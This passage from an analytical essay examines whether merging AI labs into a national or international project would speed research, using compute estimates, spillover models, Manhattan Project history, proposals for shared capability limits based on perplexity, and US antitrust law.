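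The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is much looser. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But it directs the Department of Energy to link federal datasets and the national laboratories' supercomputers for scientific research, and tells federal agencies to avoid duplicating each other's work. Companies take part through partnership agreements that protect their trade secrets. The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

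The mission is also small by the standards of AI companies. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) describes contributions from several federal agencies, and *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic pays SpaceX that much for less than two months of rented compute. Genesis therefore pools some of the government's computers but barely changes how compute is divided among the leading developers.

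Proposals for a joint international laboratory differ in whether anyone else could build advanced AI. A laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre that its member states fund together, would add one more developer to the existing ones. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the world's only developer of advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else. A single-developer model would suit the consortium, but a model that assumed it had all the world's compute might overstate its speed, because a moratorium can leave chips idle or in other uses. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments could develop AGI together, though Forethought calls most of it work in progress and does not plan to continue it.

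Dean expected China to have a single national effort by the end of 2027. The Chinese government already influences where companies build data centres through its "East Data, West Computing" programme, but companies still run their own AI projects. The government would also struggle to take over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because foreign owners and governments control them.

Chips inside China made up about 10% of the world total at the end of 2025, or roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. That is 11 times what a large Chinese lab appears to have. At the central λ of 0.6, a project using all these chips would do research at 4.2 times the pace of such a lab working in isolation. The real gain would be smaller, because Chinese developers already publish many of their methods and models.

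### Epoch AI's estimate of an American project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much compute a united American project could use. They assumed that the government would start the project and consolidate private companies' AI resources. They also assumed that spending would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. For Apollo that was 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today.

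They calculated the largest possible training run in two ways. Three years of spending at Apollo's level would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, if a fifth of the money went to non-hardware costs and the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Extending Nvidia's sales trend instead gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which was 500 times the largest run at the time and about two years ahead of the trend.

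Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho considered this feasible because power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project priority. They assumed the project would have money and political support, and they did not account for the price increases that such a large order could cause. They also warned that developers need time for test runs before scaling up a thousandfold, and that a war over Taiwan might prompt the project but also cut off its supply of chips.

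Private spending has since overtaken the assumed budget. The four large American companies' capital spending plans for 2026 total more than two and a half times the Apollo figure. If 72% of the roughly 52 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide by the end of 2026 are in the United States, the country will have about 37 million, more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for a year later. A national project would therefore matter more for putting existing chips under one organisation than for adding money.

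Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing one. They equate this to about a year of progress, since the compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. The same increase equals seven or eight months of growth in effective compute, which grows about tenfold a year. Even that gain requires chips in many places to work on one model, because the data centres would stay where they are when their ownership changed.

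### What merging the labs would gain

Suppose that the leading developers together have 45% of the world's AI compute and the best-equipped one has 12%, close to the estimates for five American companies at the end of 2025. If the leader has been working in isolation, merging them all speeds up its research by a factor of

(0.45/0.12)^λ = 3.75^0.6 = 2.2

The factor would be 1.3 if λ were 0.2 and 2.9 if λ were 0.8. This factor describes the continuing pace of research and excludes the one-off benefit of combining improvements that each lab had kept secret.

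Merging speeds up research less if the labs already learn from one another. A leader that learns nothing from the other labs runs at 0.45 times the merged project's pace. If crowding occurs across the field, a spillover of σ closes a fraction σ of the remaining 0.55 gap. If crowding occurs only within each lab, the leader gains σ times everything the others discover. The table assumes that four other labs share the remaining 33% of the world's compute equally and that discoveries spread without delay.

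| Spillover (σ) | Merged project's pace relative to the leader's, crowding across the field | Merged project's pace relative to the leader's, crowding only within each lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 |

A figure below 1 means merging slows research down. The middle column is probably more accurate when labs learn a lot from each other, for the reasons given in the worked example. If so, a well-run merger would speed up research by about 40 to 70% with a spillover of 0.25 to 0.5.

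The merged project could easily lose that advantage. At a spillover of 0.5, the advantage disappears if bureaucracy or weaker motivation slows the project by 27%. Combining companies that use different chips and software would also take time. If research stopped for three months during the merger, the project would not catch up with where the separate leader would have been until about the eleventh month. If that leader had been isolated, the project would catch up after five and a half months. In a takeoff that lasts a year or two, a merger that starts late could lose more progress than it gains.

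A government project, unlike a company, would not need to earn money, so it could move the compute that now serves customers to research. If labs use about 40% of their compute to serve customers, moving all of it would increase research compute by two-thirds and speed up research by another 36%. The public would lose access to the models, and the government would have to replace the revenue that now pays for new chips.

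The effect on researchers' motivation is less certain. Arrow argued that a secure monopolist has less reason to improve its products, but the managers of a national project racing China would not feel secure. They might work as hard as a company's managers but face less pressure to notice what users want or to abandon a favoured design. A merger would also remove rivals that might try an approach the project's leaders had rejected.

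### Forethought's case against one Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that the effects of centralising are very unclear, but its tentative best guess is that they would be bad overall, mainly because centralising would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct and a reason to sell their best systems widely. A single project could keep its best systems for itself, and would probably work so closely with the government that neither could act as an independent check on the other.

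Designers could give the project some benefits of competition. For example, it could train and test models, then share them with companies that adapt them and sell access. Forethought doubts that this arrangement would be as robust as real competition, since a powerful project's leaders could ignore or reverse it.

Centralisation would reduce racing among Western companies, but regulation might do the same without a merger. Competition can also improve safety when customers prefer safer products or companies scrutinise each other's systems. Centralisation could either ease or intensify the race with China. A larger American lead would leave more time to pause before building superintelligence, but pausing might be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China. China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan.

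A Chinese merger could cancel much of the American gain because China's compute is more fragmented. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had nearly ten times the compute that a large Chinese lab appears to have, so if both worked in isolation, OpenAI would do research 3.9 times as fast. The five American developers would have about 6.1 million H100-equivalents if they merged, and a project with all the compute located in China would have about 2 million. The American project would then do research (6.1/2)^0.6 = 2.0 times as fast as the Chinese one. This comparison favours China, since its total includes chips that run online shops and social media or are not yet installed, while the American total covers only chips that AI developers are using.

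Secrecy might give the United States more of an advantage than the merger itself. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. In the earlier two-bloc example, cutting the spillover from 0.5 to 0.25 slows a united Chinese bloc with 14% of the world's compute by about a quarter, but slows the American bloc by only about 2%. However, a bigger project would attract more serious attacks, and one theft could reveal work that several companies would otherwise keep apart. Forethought also thinks the government could provide or require strong security at several companies.

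The case for centralisation depends heavily on whether governments can regulate and protect competing labs. It also depends on the risk of losing control of AI, which Forethought's researchers put below 10%. Someone who thought that risk was much higher, and that only a single project could pause in time, might reasonably favour centralisation despite the danger of giving one project so much power.

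Forethought does not consider a single project inevitable. Rising training costs should reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. Governments could limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, those models would be about a year behind. If progress were ten times faster, they would be about five weeks behind.

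### Deliberate duplication in the Manhattan Project

A single organisation can still make several attempts at the same problem. In 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough material for an atomic bomb, so the Manhattan Project pursued several. Engineers built plants that separated the useful form of uranium with magnets, with porous barriers and, later, with heat. Reactors at Hanford in Washington state made plutonium, a different bomb material. These four production programmes accounted for about $1.4 billion of the roughly $1.9 billion the project spent by the end of 1945.

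Unlike rival companies, the project could combine its alternatives. In 1945 partly enriched uranium passed through its three uranium plants in sequence. The project could also move people to another approach when one failed. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, found that plutonium from reactors would start a chain reaction too early in the gun-like bomb they had planned. They reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a different design that a smaller group was already studying.

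A merged AI project would probably keep some duplication for the same reason. If it used a fifth of its research input on second attempts that added nothing, its pace would fall to 0.8^0.6 = 0.87 times its potential. The gain from merging with an isolated leader would drop from 2.2 to 1.9. That loss could be reasonable if the project would otherwise depend entirely on one method. Single-developer models usually leave out this choice because they fix λ regardless of who manages the research.

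Secrecy also limited how far the Manhattan Project acted as one organisation. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, gave most workers only the information they needed for their jobs. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, held seminars where its scientists could discuss the whole problem. An AI project with strict internal barriers could repeat work much as separate companies do. The barriers might not stop leaks either. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

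The wartime project was also partly international. Britain joined its bomb research to the American effort under a 1943 agreement, but an American law ended most of the sharing in 1946. Modellers should not assume that countries that pool their discoveries at the start of a takeoff will still do so at the end.

### Common limits without a merger

Companies could instead stay separate but decide together how fast to advance. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's leaders, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. A lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

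Under Altman and Brockman's plan, companies would still divide the world's chips, duplicate research and learn from each other as they do now. Only the decision to go beyond each limit would resemble that of a single developer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before developers use reinforcement learning to improve its skills:

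perplexity = e^L, where L = average of −log P(actual next token)

A token is a word or part of a word. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be the lowest perplexity that labs could reach without proving that their safeguards were good enough.

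Comparing models this way requires companies to reveal information they would normally hide. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's equivalent figures and an offer to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

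An estimate from open-weight models supports part of this objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that Epoch Capabilities Index scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% range: 35 to 75%). If the result also applies to closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Labs might lose less speed if they moved the saved pretraining compute to reinforcement learning.

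Shared limits would also affect who leads. If the leader stopped at a limit, a rival three months behind could catch up on the capped measure in three months. But the leader might keep improving its algorithms and pull ahead again when the limit rose. A takeoff model could therefore use a single developer to represent when labs are allowed to pass a limit, but it would still need separate developers to represent their research before and after that date.

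Antitrust law makes even this limited unity difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements to delay better products. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Good intentions alone would therefore not protect AI companies that agreed to slow down.

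Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each lab could adopt common limits individually. This should carry less legal risk than a joint agreement, but a company could abandon its commitment when a rival gets too close. A government could avoid both problems by making the limits law. Alternatively, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. The Act gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

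A full merger would also have to comply with the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Joint research faces fewer legal obstacles. Since 1984, American law has required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures against their harms, and has reduced the damages that members of registered ventures may have to pay. But these protections generally don't cover agreements that restrict members' other research. Without new legislation or government sponsorship, AI companies would probably find it easier to pool some of their discoveries than to agree to slow down.
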